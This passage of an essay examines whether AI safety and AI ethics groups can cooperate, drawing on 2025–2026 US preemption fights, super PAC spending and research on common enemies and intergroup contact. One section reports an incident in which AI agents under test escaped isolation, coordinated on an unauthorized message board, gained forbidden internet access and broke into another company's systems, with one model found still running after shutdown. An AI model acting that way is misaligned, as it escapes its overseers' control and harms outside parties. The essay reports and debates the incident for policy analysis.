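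On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Even Ted Cruz, who had championed it, voted to take it out. The margin makes it hard to believe that either AI community was indispensable. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) quotes Public Citizen's account of who defeated the ban, which lists Democrats, Republicans, social conservatives, parents' rights groups, medical professionals and child protection groups, but neither AI community.

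The goal kept coming back, and the camp had shown that shared tasks need to be repeated. In November 2025 Donald Trump and House Republican leaders tried to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill. The text released on 7 December omitted it, but four days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order requires the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and makes states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order also moved part of the fight to the courts, where a few lawyers do most of the work and allies have less to do together.

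### Who joined against the June draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the draft as combining binding duties for the largest developers with a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The draft would have kept general laws and state rules for systems already in use.

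People on both the AI safety and AI ethics sides objected at once. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes separate objections from Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, and Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Carson praised state lawmakers for "fighting for families and communities", which someone on the ethics side could also have said.

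Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, was more torn. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety anyone had proposed, but thought its sweeping pre-emption made it harmful overall. Someone with no interest in frontier safety would not have had to weigh the two.

On 18 June Demand Progress sent congressional leaders a letter from more than 130 groups. The Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, a reprint of the announcement, names seven other signers: the service workers' union SEIU, the Center for Biological Diversity, Common Cause, the Consumer Federation of America, Public Citizen, Young People's Alliance and UltraViolet Action. None of the seven is an AI safety or AI ethics research organisation. They were presumably chosen because members of Congress would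 recognise them, so the full list may well be more mixed.

The letter does show that some people in this coalition had paid attention to the safety side. Demand Progress (2026) cites Americans for Responsible Innovation for the history of the defence bill. The copy that the watchdog group Check My Ads published concedes that the draft contained important proposals worth considering without the pre-emption, including new rule-making powers for the federal centre that evaluates AI models.

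An organisation can cite another or agree with one of its proposals without planning a campaign with it. One group organised the letter and the rest added their names. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress to Reject the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) describes its own part as having "signed-on". The AFL-CIO and Americans for Responsible Innovation issued their own statements. Another letter came from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). All these people may have been in regular contact, which a list of signatures would not show. But the public evidence shows only parallel efforts, which require much less cooperation than the boys in the Robbers Cave experiment needed.

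### From the June draft to H.R. 9925

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. Trahan's office describes it as an updated version of the parts of the June draft that concerned the Commerce Department. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that most of the rest went into eleven other bills, which the House Science Committee approved in July. The groups that signed the June letter were therefore opposing a broader clause than the one in H.R. 9925, and their signatures do not show what they think of the new one.

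On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a further revision, which would change the bill to what she calls "floor preemption". The federal law would override state laws that protect people less than it does, but leave more protective ones in force. She had not released the full text by the end of that month, so the July text is the latest available.

| | June draft | H.R. 9925, July text | November summary |
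|---|---|---|---|
| State rules it would block | Laws specifically regulating how companies develop AI models | New duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting | Rules less protective than the federal ones |
| Duration | Three years unless Congress renewed it | No time limit in the clause | Not known without the text |
| What states would keep | General laws and rules for AI in use | General laws, rules for deployers and users, protection of minors, rules for the state's own use of AI | More protective laws as well |

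The June and July drafts are worded similarly, but the difference between them matters to the ethics community. According to Saxena, Trahan's office had told people that the ban in the June draft would apply to AB 2013, the California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and to parts of another law on watermarks. The researchers who replied to the pause letter in 2023 had asked for both training data disclosure and watermarks. The July ban covers rules about disclosing training only if the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk, so AB 2013 would probably survive.

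Most of the state laws that the July text blocks are the safety community's own achievements. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists three frontier-model laws as targets: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The safety community would get a lot in return. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), large developers would have to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risk. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also need an assessment by a licensed outside body. The Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and developers that ignored the order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day.

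The ethics community would get much less from the bill. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A hiring system that unfairly rejected a million applicants would not meet this definition, however much harm it did.

A company's lawyers might also use gaps in the drafting. The ban covers obligations on "artificial intelligence developers", which the clause defines as anyone who builds, trains or owns a model, with no minimum size. Its part on incident reporting begins with "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and does not limit every example to catastrophes. If a state ordered developers to report cases of discrimination, a company could argue that a failed bias filter is a failed safety measure. The argument looks weak, since the heading refers to frontier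 AI and the next item to catastrophic harm. But the June signers had warned that "preemption does not have to win in court to win", because the cost of a lawsuit can deter a state even if the company would lose.

The word "new" is also ambiguous. Read literally, a ban on imposing new obligations might leave existing state laws alone. But the sponsors' summary lists three statutes already enacted, which suggests that by "new" the sponsors mean obligations beyond the federal ones.

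Even people who follow the subject closely mix up the two bills. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that in December the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticised a three-year pre-emption provision in the frontier bill. That limit was in the June draft, but the clause in the July text has no end date.

### How a bill can divide allies

Allies can oppose a ban by agreeing only to reject it, but an actual bill gives each of them different things to win and lose. Within a week of Rep. Lori Trahan introducing H.R. 9925, her office collected praise for it in *What They’re Saying* from people at nine organisations, including Encode, the Institute for Law & AI, Secure AI Now and AVERI, which works on auditing AI. Bullock, who had judged the June draft harmful on balance, called its successor by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced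 anywhere. None of the seven groups named in the announcement of the June letter appears on the list.

A sponsor's press release deliberately leaves out critics, so it doesn't show the full range of opinion. Some safety groups also withheld full support. Americans for Responsible Innovation published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), and AVERI wanted the bill to leave state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready. The July text gives large developers a year to publish their plans, but its clause on state laws has no such delay.

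The split is not simply between safety and ethics. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft of the FRONTIER Act because its pre-emption of state law reached too far. After the sponsors narrowed the clause, the group called the Act the best proposal so far, according to *ICYMI* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The sponsors could negotiate the clause's scope, but no narrower version would satisfy an organisation that objects to any federal ceiling on state law.

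The bigger problem for the theory of superordinate goals is that the safety community may now have another partner. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told the conference where Saxena heard him that both the large AI developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside auditing. If those two groups can pass a bill together, the safety community no longer needs the ethics community's help to pass it. In the invented example, this would raise the safety community's chance without the ethics side from 0.1 towards 0.5. The ethics side would then see its rivals make a deal with the companies, as many of its members have long suspected them of doing.

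The November revision could reverse this. Companies mainly want a federal law so that they can stop dealing with the states, and a floor does much less to achieve that. If they lose interest, the safety community will have to look for votes elsewhere, and a floor is what the June signers asked for. Democrats also won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the midterm elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and many of their usual allies signed the June letter. The two communities may therefore need each other more in 2027 than they did in the summer of 2026.

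Legislators can also try to write bills that both sides want to keep supporting. Fiefia's HB 286 in Utah would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and, for big chatbots that children were likely to use, a child protection plan. It passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed". A combined bill gives both sides a reason to campaign for it, but it also contains more for opponents to object to.

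### Who defended Colorado

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is a test of the opposite case, because it dealt almost entirely with the ethics community's concerns. It required companies that build or use AI for decisions in areas such as jobs, loans and housing to take reasonable care against discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged it in court. Colorado gave in before any judge had ruled, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement focused on giving people notice.

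The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the commission suggested that the Colorado law might expose a company to federal liability. EPIC answered that the commission had no authority to override state law.

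It is harder to find safety organisations in this fight. When Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now praised the FRONTIER Act for building on "all the great work occurring at the state level", he named California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier safety laws. He added "and elsewhere", which may include Colorado. One remark in a press release is weak evidence, and safety groups that fought the ten-year ban in 2025 were protecting Colorado's law along with those of other states. But no one seems to have documented a safety organisation defending Colorado's law specifically.

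Help in the other direction has been more visible. The consumer groups and unions that signed the June letter opposed a measure that its supporters promoted mainly as a way to federalise the three frontier safety laws. They did so chiefly because they feared losing rules on children, fraud and work. In a letter the month before, Tech Oversight Project (2026) had worried about losing Massachusetts's law against deepfake revenge pornography and state laws to protect children online. The groups' opposition nonetheless defended the frontier safety laws, which matter a great deal to the safety community.

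If safety groups want to test whether a shared campaign produces goodwill, defending an anti-discrimination law like Colorado's would be a good start. Members of the ethics community already suspect that safety people care only about the dangers they work on themselves. Defending such a law would be better evidence against this than another statement about common ground, because it would take money and staff time without advancing the safety community's goals on catastrophic risk.

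### Agreeing on a law for different reasons

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, two AI governance researchers, proposed in 2021 that the two communities stop waiting for philosophical agreement. They borrowed the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observed that judges often agree on how to decide a case while disagreeing about the principle behind it. One judge may uphold a rule because it protects liberty, and another because it makes people better off. Stix and Maas argued that people with near-term and long-term concerns could likewise work together on selected policies that both find useful, while keeping their own perspectives.

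This describes the 2025 campaign very well. Amodei wanted to keep the states free to act because AI was moving so fast, while Public Citizen wanted to protect privacy and democratic government, and neither had to persuade the other. Similarly, an ethics researcher who considers loss of control a fantasy can support outside audits because they might find bias, and a safety researcher can support the same audits because they might find deception. The two communities disagree mainly about how likely a catastrophe is, so it helps greatly that they don't have to settle that question first.

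But when people support a text for different reasons, their agreement covers only that text. If the text changes, they go back to their own reasons, which may now lead them to different positions. With audits, for example, the two researchers return to their old argument as soon as someone has to decide what the auditors should test for and how much of the budget to spend on it. H.R. 9925 limits the audits to catastrophic risk.

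The thirsty boys at the camp who searched for the fault in the water supply all had the same reason for doing it, and each could see the others working on a problem he shared. Two organisations that sign a letter for unrelated reasons, by contrast, may learn only that their interests happened to coincide. To keep the peace, they might even avoid discussing their reasons, and each could then go on believing the worst about the other's.

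Stix and Maas were proposing a way to get policy made, and a coalition can pass a useful law without reducing prejudice between its members. That their method might not improve attitudes is therefore no criticism of it. To develop warmer attitudes, though, the communities would need to do more than sign the same document. They could, for example, draft an audit standard together, with each responsible for a different part, and then run the audit on a real system. That would give them distinct roles and a result that neither could produce alone.

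### Organisations and researchers

Nearly all the cooperation in these fights took place between organisations. Campaign directors, lobbyists and general counsels decided what to sign, and forming alliances is part of their job. A lobbyist for a consumer group can work with a safety group one day and against it a few days later without changing her opinion of it. A fairness researcher at a university may not know that any of this happened, and an engineer working on oversight at an AI company may know about the letter but not about the people who wrote it.

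Attitudes may spread from one group to the other, since researchers advise these organisations, testify for them and sometimes go to work for them, and the SB 1047 sponsors had to explain their concerns to each other for months. But if researchers hear about the FRONTIER Act mainly from colleagues who feel that the other side betrayed them, close cooperation among lobbyists could leave the researchers more hostile than before.

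The next version of the bill would be a good occasion to survey researchers' attitudes before and after. If the survey also asked who had worked on the bill with someone from the other side, it could show whether their attitudes changed more than those of researchers whose organisations had merely signed something. The result would be interesting even if the bill failed, because the 1977 experiment implies that former rivals who had worked together and lost should trust each other less.

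## Shared opponents and shared threats

Some of the organisations that defended state AI laws in 2025 had little in common except their opponents. When people or groups cooperate more because they face the same opponent, researchers call it the common-enemy effect. *Common-Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021) reviews work on it from several disciplines, in which the enemy may be a person, a group or nature. Unlike a broken truck or a dry tap, a hostile group can respond, for example by offering one ally a private deal or attacking whichever ally looks weaker.

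### How an enemy makes people cooperate

Some of the theories De Jaegher reviews start from pooled defence, the idea that each person's contribution matters more when everyone is under threat. *Cooperation and the common enemy effect* explains why an enemy can produce more cooperation than a natural danger. Every sandbag helps against a flood, so each group is tempted to leave the work to the other. But an enemy attacks the weakest point, so everyone is only as safe as the least defended group.

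In an invented example, each of two groups can defend itself by giving up 3 points. Against a natural threat, each group that defends adds 2 points to both groups' payoffs. Against an enemy, each group receives 4 points if both defend, and neither receives anything otherwise.

| What the groups do | Payoff to this group, natural threat | Payoff to this group, enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Both defend | 1 | 1 |
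| Only this group defends | −1 | −3 |
| Only the other group defends | 2 | 0 |
| Neither defends | 0 | 0 |

A group facing the natural threat always does better by leaving the defense to the other group, but a group facing the enemy should defend if it expects the other to do so. However, a group that defends alone now loses so much that it needs to be more than 75% sure the other will defend too. An enemy therefore makes cooperation possible between groups that trust each other, but may make no difference to groups that don't.

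In other models, the effect looks even less dependable. De Jaegher and Hoyer (2016), in *Collective action and the common enemy effect*, find that an intelligent attacker changes how people defend themselves only if the defenders have to show their defences first and the attacker can't commit to striking at random. In Hoyer and De Jaegher (2023), *Network disruption and the common-enemy effect*, an enemy who attacks the links between people can push them to build a better network or make the network fall apart. De Jaegher (2017), in *By-product mutualism with evolving common enemies*, describes how adversity can discourage cooperation when the defenders' efforts depend heavily on each other and cooperating requires little sacrifice. These are mathematical results about what could happen, and they give no reason to assume that any two groups with a common enemy will become allies.

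An enemy also changes whom people compare themselves with. In the earlier metacontrast example, two research camps looked like one group once opponents of regulation arrived. De Jaegher's review includes related models based on the saying "the enemy of my enemy is my friend."

Conflict with an enemy can also silence disagreement on one's own side. Sherif cites Gardner Murphy's studies in India, where being a good Hindu or a good Muslim meant believing the worst of the other group and ignoring favourable information about it. Sherif adds that a leader who strays too far from the group's mood in negotiations will lose his followers. Two groups allied against a third might likewise treat criticism of each other as help for the enemy. An ethics researcher who thinks a safety group's tests are poor may keep that opinion but not voice it until their joint campaign is over.

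### Whether a threat unites people for long

Sherif thought that uniting the groups against a common enemy had worked at his 1949 camp, but that this method leads to larger conflicts. The peace at the camp also didn't last. A study by the political scientist Nicholas Sambanis seems to support Sherif's concern, judging by the title of a summary of it, *External Threat Increases National Identity, But Mostly by Fueling Outgroup Hostility*. If the same holds for researchers, the safety and ethics communities might grow closer mainly by becoming more hostile to somebody else.

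*Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (Myrick, 2021) tested in three studies whether a shared foreign enemy reduces conflict between Democrats and Republicans, and found little support for the idea. Commentators have often blamed that conflict on the loss of the Soviet Union as an enemy, and some hope that China will replace it.

In one study she used 1,457 Gallup surveys to compare how the president's party and the other party rated him. During security crises the gap between their ratings narrowed by 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is the ordinary spread of an outcome, and 0.1 is small.) By the next survey, usually a week or two later, the effect had halved and was no longer statistically significant. There is some evidence that it lasted longer in the most serious crises. In election years the gap widened by two to four times as much as it narrowed during crises.

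Myrick also measured how easily a computer could identify a member of Congress's party from what they said about foreign adversaries. Members used to sound less partisan about a country when the United States was in a crisis with it, but that pattern has since disappeared.

Her third study was an experiment with 2,500 American adults in June 2019. A fifth of them read nothing, and the rest read about security threats from China, taken from a real intelligence assessment. Reading about China did not make people warmer towards the other party. It brought Republicans' and Democrats' views of China closer together only when the warning came from non-partisan experts, and moved them further apart when the warning came with a cue from a party politician.

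The AI communities don't compete in elections, so a threat might unite them for longer than it united the American parties. The result about party cues is more worrying. If a safety organisation announces a danger in its own community's vocabulary, ethics researchers may react to the messenger before they consider the danger.

### AI companies as the enemy

AI companies are the obvious candidates for a shared opponent. The ethics side has long worried about their power, and the AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* describes how their laboratories dominate machine learning conferences and shape research to suit the industry. Some activists who worry about extinction make similar criticisms. In a recording broadcast by Democracy Now!, Wynd Kaufmyn, believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI development, blamed AI for surveillance, lost jobs and suicides. She then accused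 technology executives of knowingly putting all of humanity at risk.

But many safety researchers work for these companies, and others rely on them for money or access. An engineer at Anthropic may believe it is safest for careful people to build the most capable systems, and an ethics researcher may regard that engineer as part of the problem. The ethics side would have to ask some of its potential allies to campaign against their own employers in order to make the companies a common enemy.

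Researchers who depend on a company can still produce findings that are true. According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, OpenAI gave two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, limited access to its records for six days after its agents had attacked another company. Their report was embarrassing for OpenAI. But OpenAI had chosen which records they could see, and those records didn't cover the period when the agents attacked OpenAI's own network.

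Some people on the safety side now have grievances that ethics researchers will recognise. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, in The Nation, reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Former employees like these are probably the easiest members of the safety community for ethics researchers to work with, because few would suspect them of protecting an employer.

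*Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 open letter by AI company employees that companies endorsed, shows how an opponent can stop seeming like an opponent. If a company agrees with its critics, people who trust the company have less reason to fight it, but people who distrust it may suspect a trick and begin to doubt the critics too.

Timnit Gebru has been suspicious of such agreement. She spoke to Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, two days after Donald Trump and several technology executives signed voluntary safety standards. She argued that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei market their systems as "all-knowing" and lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. The same objection would apply to a letter that companies endorse. One test of the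 charge is whether a company still supports a measure once a legislature proposes to make it binding.

### Leading the Future and the committees against it

A political lobby is a simpler opponent than a whole industry, because fewer people in either community work for it. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It backs candidates who want faster AI deployment and oppose AI rules that vary by state.

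The network seemed to threaten anyone who wanted regulation. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said it had tried to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding both AI safety and tech regulation, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Its main target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written AI safety rules and was running for Congress. Pooled defence is meant for attacks like this, because other legislators could see what might happen to them if nobody helped Bores.

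Much of the help Bores received came from the AI industry. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, citing CNBC, reports that a Leading the Future committee spent $8.3 million against him, while a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost the June primary by 35% to 39%.

Public First's ties to Anthropic complicate an alliance between safety campaigners and the ethics community. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Public First, the main rival to Leading the Future, supports tighter regulation and received $1 million from Amodei. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not be used for elections. A safety campaigner may see Public First as a defence against the industry, while an ethics researcher who counts Anthropic as part of that industry will see two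 AI companies fighting over which rules they prefer.

By 20 October 2026, the groups that wanted stronger safeguards had spent $32.1 million on the primaries, compared with about $26 million by Leading the Future. They had spent $6.9 million on the general election, while Leading the Future had spent about $8 million.

Leading the Future avoided most of the close races in November. Only 5% of direct spending by the AI super PACs went to contested general election races, and in September Brockman backed out of donating a further $25 million. The network still had $34 million in cash shortly before the election, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), so it was not short of money. Its riskiest candidates mostly lost. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, says the network plans to keep spending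 in the 2028 campaign.

People have less reason to put up with awkward allies when their shared opponent is losing, although the 2028 elections may keep some of them together. The groups opposing it also differ in their ties to Anthropic's money. Guardrails Alliance, which is critical of AI, has promised to oppose candidates backed by the industry. A group like that would suit ethics researchers better than Public First, provided it took no money from AI companies.

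These committees also show that the common-enemy effect can work without much friendship between the two communities. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen combined their worries, without having to decide which was more serious, when he told Sledge that people dislike AI systems whose makers say they will "automate jobs and maybe kill us all".

### Officials who oppose regulation

Since 2025, federal officials who want to block state AI laws have given the two communities another shared opponent, as the broad campaign against the ten-year ban showed. But some of these officials attack the safety community with an argument that ethics researchers also use. A reporter told a PBS programme that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, describes Anthropic's warnings of doom as regulatory capture. Gebru says almost the same about Anthropic, although she wants the law to hold AI companies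 liable. An ethics researcher may therefore agree with Sacks about Anthropic while opposing his policies.

Choosing officials as the enemy could also make the alliance partisan. In a Florida race, a super PAC that wanted stricter AI rules and a greater role for states spent nearly $857,000 on the Republican candidate, according to CNBC. Safety groups that need Republican votes would be reluctant to join an alliance against Republicans, as would many ethics researchers if the alliance helped elect them. Myrick's results suggest that even a real threat can divide people once the issue is associated with a party.

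Even a friendly politician can fail to bring the two sides together. Senator Bernie Sanders, a long-standing critic of corporate power, held a panel on the existential threat of AI with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. In a podcast episode about the panel, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (2026), Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna described it as the latest stop in Sanders's "descent into doomerism". His dislike of technology companies evidently did not outweigh their objection to his guests.

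### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the outside world and from each other. According to CBS News, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board, and 700 took part in the attack.

Many in the safety community saw this as the kind of event they had been warning about. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety company Apollo Research, called it "clear evidence that the world currently doesn't know how to build these systems safely". Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate it for METR and Redwood, wrote that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

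Gebru blamed OpenAI. The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026) quotes her calling the company's announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". She wrote that she had expected somebody to go to prison, but the press was discussing "rogue" models instead of what OpenAI had done. In the same article, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container. He said people would demand transparency, accountability and better guardrails rather than admire the chemical.

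Three years earlier, Gebru and the institute had been on opposite sides of a public quarrel. Now they objected to the same announcement for similar reasons, and both wanted someone to hold the company to account. But Chaudhry also wanted protection against worse spills in future, which presupposes that the product is getting more dangerous, and Gebru did not say that it was.

Nguyen and colleagues call the incident a series of ordinary failures in safeguards and management, and say there is no evidence that anyone was unable to control the agents. On their timeline, OpenAI staff saw the agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access on 26 May, but did not shut them down. After a more serious alert in early July, OpenAI made partial fixes and resumed the tests, and the break-in began three days later. Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to start with the managers'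 decisions, because asking why a model behaved as it did helps the company present the incident as unforeseeable.

This is a good argument about blame, but it doesn't resolve the safety community's main worry. A better-run company might well have stopped the tests in May, but the same precautions might not work on a more capable system that was better at hiding what it did. At the end of the timeline, OpenAI shut down the research models on 23 July and then found one still running on 29 July, which could be due to careless management, weak control or both.

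The METR and Redwood report concentrated on the agents' behaviour and did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Nguyen and colleagues concentrated on the safeguards instead, so the two investigations could have complemented each other. But Nguyen and colleagues treat the focus on behaviour as a danger to accountability.

Some officials combined the two concerns. Formosa Deportiva reported on a letter to Congress from the attorneys general of 23 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa. They cited the incident and asked for federal oversight of safety testing and international cooperation to pace the development of AI. They also said they were using existing state laws against the companies, the remedy Gebru favours.

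There is little sign that the incident changed what prominent ethics researchers think about loss of control. In October Gebru still called claims of existential risk overblown. t3n's *Superintelligenz oder Hype?* (2026) reports that she and Bender both warned against breathless hype about superintelligence. In November she appeared on the podcast episode *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026), whose host, Duran, asked whether the apocalyptic story was a marketing scheme. The journalist Eoin Higgins went further in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), arguing that people who panicked had uncritically accepted the industry's own account of how powerful its agents were.

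The two sides therefore moved closer on the remedy, at least on holding OpenAI responsible, but hardly at all on the cause. One explanation, based on Myrick's experiment, is that neither main source could serve as the non-partisan expert. The announcement that made headlines came from OpenAI, which ethics researchers distrust, and the most detailed account came from two safety organisations.

### Futerman's case for a broad coalition

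In 2023, Gideon Futerman, who had worked on the politics of solar geoengineering, argued that the AI safety and AI ethics communities already have the same opponent. In his view, the harms of AI, whether biased decisions or extinction, come from a few companies with the power to take risks on everyone's behalf. These companies do damage by overselling AI systems and putting them in charge of things if the systems are stupid, and they are risking everyone's lives if AI is close to superintelligence. People can therefore agree that somebody must curb the companies without settling which of these is true.

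Stix and Maas proposed agreement on selected policies, but Futerman wants a political movement. He thinks both communities have an interest in slowing or stopping research into the most advanced systems, reducing hype and getting the public to scrutinise what companies build. He suggests using competition law, liability, copyright suits and limits on computing power. As a precedent, he says much smaller coalitions held back solar geoengineering for at least a decade. He also warned that enthusiasts for faster AI were starting to treat the two communities as one enemy, and might defeat both while the communities quarrelled with each other.

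Futerman offers each side a reason to ally with the other. He argues that the ethics community understood corporate power earlier and has been better at deflating hype, while the safety community brings urgency and the habit of thinking about systems that don't exist yet. But the urgency is a problem for people who think talk of extinction is itself hype. Futerman suggests using that talk against AI companies, but Gebru objects that the companies already use it themselves.

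Another objection is that corporate power may not cause every danger. Many safety researchers think that controlling a very capable system is an unsolved technical problem, so even an accountable public laboratory could lose control of one. A police force can also misuse a simple facial recognition system that no leading AI company built. Curbing a few companies would reduce these dangers only if those companies were causing them.

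Futerman's plan also depends on naming the enemy. He singled out OpenAI and DeepMind, but many safety researchers work at such companies or hope to influence them from inside. He asked the safety community to put more of its effort into public opposition, though not to end technical research. Safety researchers who accepted might get on better with ethics researchers but worse with their colleagues.

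One objection in the discussion under his essay is that a safety researcher might stop saying something she believes because her allies in AI ethics would find it strange. A commenter replies that this is probably a real drawback, but that allies also know things one's own group doesn't. The reply seems right only if the allies keep arguing with each other, and people are most tempted to stop when they are fighting a common enemy.

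Futerman writes that people in the two communities have serious personal and ethical problems with one another, and that they can leave those problems unsolved while they fight the companies. He doesn't claim that the coalition would make its members like each other.

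## How well contact between groups works

Psychologists who study contact have been more hopeful than Futerman, who promised cooperation without friendship. The American psychologist Gordon Allport set out the contact hypothesis in *The Nature of Prejudice* in 1954, the year of the Robbers Cave camp. He drew on studies suggesting that white Americans became less prejudiced against black Americans when housing and workplaces desegregated. He claimed that prejudice may fall through "equal status contact between majority and minority groups in the pursuit of common goals" (quoted in Paluck, Green and Green, 2019, *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*). He thought the effect would be much larger if laws, customs or the local atmosphere supported the contact.

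Researchers usually list four conditions for contact between groups to work well. The groups need equal status in the situation, whatever their standing elsewhere. They need a common goal, and they have to cooperate to reach it. Authorities, law or custom must also support the contact. People can share a goal without cooperating, as when salespeople all want their firm to do well but compete for a single bonus.

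Allport expected little benefit from contact that lacked these conditions. He wrote of casual contact, "the more contact the more trouble", and the food fights at Robbers Cave fit that description.

Psychologists have proposed that contact might work by making people less anxious about meeting the other group again, helping them see things from its side, or teaching them that some of their beliefs about it are false. In 2008 Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp compared these three pathways and found that gaining knowledge mattered least. If that holds for AI researchers, reading the other field's best papers would do less good than spending an afternoon with one of their authors. But knowledge may matter more here than in most cases, because so many of each side's complaints are about what the other side supposedly believes.

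### From 515 studies to 41

In 2006 Pettigrew and Tropp pooled 515 studies of contact, with about 250,000 participants in 38 countries. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) reports the average reduction in prejudice as 0.43 standard deviations. People with more contact also thought better of the whole group and even of groups they had not met. Allport's conditions did not seem essential. Pettigrew and Tropp concluded that researchers had little need to show again that contact can reduce prejudice.

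But 71% of their studies were surveys, and only 5% were experiments. Tolerant people are more willing to mix with other groups, so a survey would find less prejudice among people with more contact even if contact had never changed anyone's mind. A survey of AI researchers would have the same problem. If safety researchers with friends in the ethics community turned out to be warmer towards it, we wouldn't know whether the friendships had caused this or whether they had felt that way before making the friends.

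Paluck, Green and Green therefore kept only studies that assigned contact at random and measured the results at least a day after contact began. They found 27 such studies. Contact reduced prejudice in 24 of 27 comparisons, and the average effect was 0.39 standard deviations, close to the earlier figure.

Paluck and her colleagues also found that larger studies showed weaker effects. This often happens when researchers publish small studies with strong results and leave those with disappointing results unpublished. When they projected the trend to a study of infinite size, the estimated effect was about zero (−0.01). That projection is very uncertain, with a range from −0.46 to 0.43, so it doesn't rule out the original average. For three of the studies, researchers had published a detailed analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The average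 effect in those three was 0.016, compared with 0.451 in the others, which is worrying, though three studies are too few to settle much.

The participants in the 27 studies were also a poor match for professional researchers. About half the studies were done with college students, and no study of racial or ethnic contact included anyone over 25.

Matt Lowe, an economist at the University of British Columbia, tried to avoid the problem of missing results by starting from the public registrations that many researchers now file before they run an experiment. He searched three registries and identified 53 suitable contact experiments among 2,483 registrations. He found results for 41 of them, with 39,623 participants, and counted only the outcomes that the researchers had named beforehand as their main ones.

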